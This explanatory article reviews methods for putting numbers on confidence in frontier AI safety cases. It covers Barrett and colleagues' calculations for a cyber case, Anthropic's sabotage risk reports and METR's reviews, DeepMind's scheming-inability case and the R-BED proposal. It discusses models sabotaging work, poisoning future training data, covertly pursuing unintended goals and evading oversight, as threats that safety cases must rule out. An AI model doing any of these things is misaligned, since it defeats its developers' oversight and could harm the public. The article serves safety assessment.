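Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for any part of this argument, and the seven-day claim is only a fragment of a larger case. It would be hard even for a claim that the developer can test repeatedly. To be 99.3% confident that emergency shutdowns fail less than 1% of the time, a developer would need 492 successful drills in a row. The drills would also have to resemble a real emergency, in which executives would have to give up revenue to shut the system down.

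One remedy they suggest is to support the same claim with several different arguments. If a developer had two independent arguments of seven parts each, and either was enough to establish the claim, each part would need only about 96.8% confidence to meet the 95% target. But if the two arguments might fail together, the guaranteed confidence is only that of the stronger argument, whose parts would again need 99.3% each.

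Another option is Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method, which let assessors raise a result by hand to give credit for an argument that takes many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. No adjustment can raise confidence in a conjunction above the confidence in its weakest part, which here is 0.60.

### Which doubts to tackle first

Barrett and colleagues distrust the absolute values, but they use the numbers to decide which objections to investigate first. One objection is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for many weeks. Another is that executives under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the first objection would raise the detection figure from 0.6 to 0.85, and refuting the second would raise the removal figure from 0.8 to 0.9.

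| | Product rule | Total doubt | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assessed | 0.17 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Objection about detection refuted | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Objection about shutdown refuted | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0 |

The sum-of-doubts method cannot rank the two objections, because its lower bound on confidence is zero in every row. The total doubt ranks them in the same order as the product rule. A developer whose bound stays at zero should therefore track the total doubt, which would have to fall from 1.50 to 0.05 to guarantee 95% confidence.

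Barrett and colleagues combine this gain with the chance that the objection is right and the effort of investigating it:

priority = (probability that the objection is right + gain in confidence if refuted) / effort

With their hypothetical inputs, the detection objection scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 and the shutdown objection scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. The gain hardly affects either score because the probability is roughly ten or more times as large. They allow the three inputs to be weighted and advise testing how much the weights change the ranking of the objections.

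These inputs also show how an assessor can contradict themselves without noticing. If the detection objection has a 75% chance of being right, confidence in detection has to be an average over both outcomes:

0.6 = 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × x

This makes x about 0.52. The assessor would have to believe that, even if new kinds of attack go unnoticed for weeks, monitoring probably detects every one of them within a day. If the objection instead defeats the claim completely, confidence in detection should be 0.21 and the product for the whole fragment about 0.06.

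Barrett and colleagues describe the 0.6 as a baseline that leaves the objections out. In that case, refuting the objection should only restore confidence to 0.6, and the increase to 0.85 has no basis. They leave open whether refuting an objection should raise confidence or merely restore it. That depends on whether the assessor had already allowed for the objection, which a safety case should record beside each number.

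### Is it worth putting numbers on confidence?

Barrett and colleagues wanted numbers so that decision-makers would have something finer than "safe" or "not safe" and developers would know when they had done enough. After trying the calculation, they doubt that it can serve either purpose at present, because confidence in a complete version of the cyber case could easily fall to zero. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are most useful for comparing arguments and trying out changes. They also found that producing estimates can improve a safety case.

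Safety practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Novel attacks add a difficulty that better estimates may not solve. The case relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee such attacks, but if any doubt remains about the monitoring, someone has to assess those same unforeseen attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, and think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce them.

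They also suggest putting a probability inside the main claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in an illustrative safety case for a coding agent. Its main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The number makes the standard clear, but the assessor still has to state their confidence in the claim. If they are 95% confident and there is no fallback claim, the worst-case probability of harm is slightly over 5%.

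### What developers publish

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed arguments about the risks of their models, but neither appears to publish numerical confidence in its sub-claims.

Anthropic rates risk in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned autonomous actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) organises its argument about sabotage under numbered claims, much like a safety case.

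METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report covers eight routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and estimates the strength of each factor that reduces the risk. It also makes four general claims that count against sabotage on every route. These claims create dependence, because if one is false, the risk could be higher on all eight routes at once.

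The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell from these words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The August report breaks expected harm down into products of probabilities, but it rates most of the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so readers cannot calculate the products.

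Several of those ratings also share the premise that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight. Without that premise, the absence of observed misconduct would be much weaker evidence. An assessor who put numbers on the ratings therefore could not treat them as independent.

Numbers might not be reliable, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence and cites METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

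Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer to the kind of argument these calculations need. Its claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers found no analysis of how critical the system was, or of how much rigour its safety case therefore needed.

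The reviewers most doubted the claim that severe harm requires such stealth. Software failures have caused widespread disruption and large losses without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

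A hypothetical example shows why this objection matters. Suppose an assessor has confidence 0.90 that the model lacks the stealth, 0.90 that it lacks the awareness, and 0.70 that harm would require both. The argument only needs the model to lack at least one of these abilities, and confidence that it does is between 0.90 and 1. Confidence in the whole argument is then between 0.60 and 0.70. Better tests of stealth and awareness could not raise it above 0.70, even if the tests were fully independent.

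Two of the reviewers also tried formal measures of how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

### What a decision-maker should receive

For executives and regulators, Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page visual summary that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. They advise stating the chance of a bad outcome rather than a good one, because people take more risks when they hear "90% safe" than "10% unsafe". They also recommend defining terms such as "unacceptable risk" and testing whether readers understand the summary. In their mock-up for the cyber case, calculated confidence is low while the other ratings are high, which they expect would rightly prompt questions.

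A single calculated figure would not answer those questions. For the seven-day argument, a decision-maker who saw only 0.17 would not know that it assumes independence, and one who saw only zero might take it for an estimate rather than a lower bound. A more useful statement would be:

- **Interval:** the doubt is at least 0.40 and could be as high as 1, whatever the dependence.
- **Assumptions:** if all seven judgements are independent, the doubt is 0.83. The stages share a team and a budget, so they probably are not.
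- **Main sources of doubt:** whether monitoring detects every novel attack within a day (0.40), and whether the shutdown test resembled a real emergency (0.30).

The decision depends on how the sub-claims are related only when the interval contains the required confidence, which it does not here. If all seven sub-claims had confidence 0.99, the interval would be 0.93 to 0.99, which contains a required confidence of 0.95. The product rule would give 0.932, which is too low. But if four fifths of the doubt in each sub-claim came from one shared cause, confidence would be at least 0.978, which is enough. The decision-maker would then need to see the evidence for that shared cause.

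*R-BED*, published in November 2026, applies a similar discipline to individual claims. Developers must record any remaining risk as an upper bound or state that they cannot give one, so that they never silently treat it as zero. As well as the Fréchet interval for two controls, its table of bounds gives the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence in a claim about a failure rate:

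| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The table also shows how to estimate a control's effect cautiously. In its hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 does with it. The raw rates suggest that the control prevents about 96% of the harm. *R-BED* instead divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it, which gives 0.41, so it credits the control with preventing only 59%. Each of these two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so by the sum of doubts the true ratio is no higher than 0.41 with at least 95% confidence.

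An invented example of a customer-service agent shows how the bounds inform a decision. Before testing, the developer decides that at most 10% of forced attempts at an oversized refund may succeed. The first 25 attempts all fail, but the upper limit on the success rate is still 13.7%, so the claim is "unresolved". The developer adds a separate authorisation check, and an independent reviewer makes 60 more attempts, which also fail. The upper limit falls to 6.0% and the claim becomes "supported". The agent may then handle 5% of support tickets for 30 days, but a major change to the model would invalidate the evidence.

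*R-BED*, a proposal that nobody has yet validated in practice, deliberately avoids an overall score, so a strong result for one claim cannot hide a weak result for another. But it is easy to miss how doubt accumulates across claims. If each of forty "supported" claims has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%.
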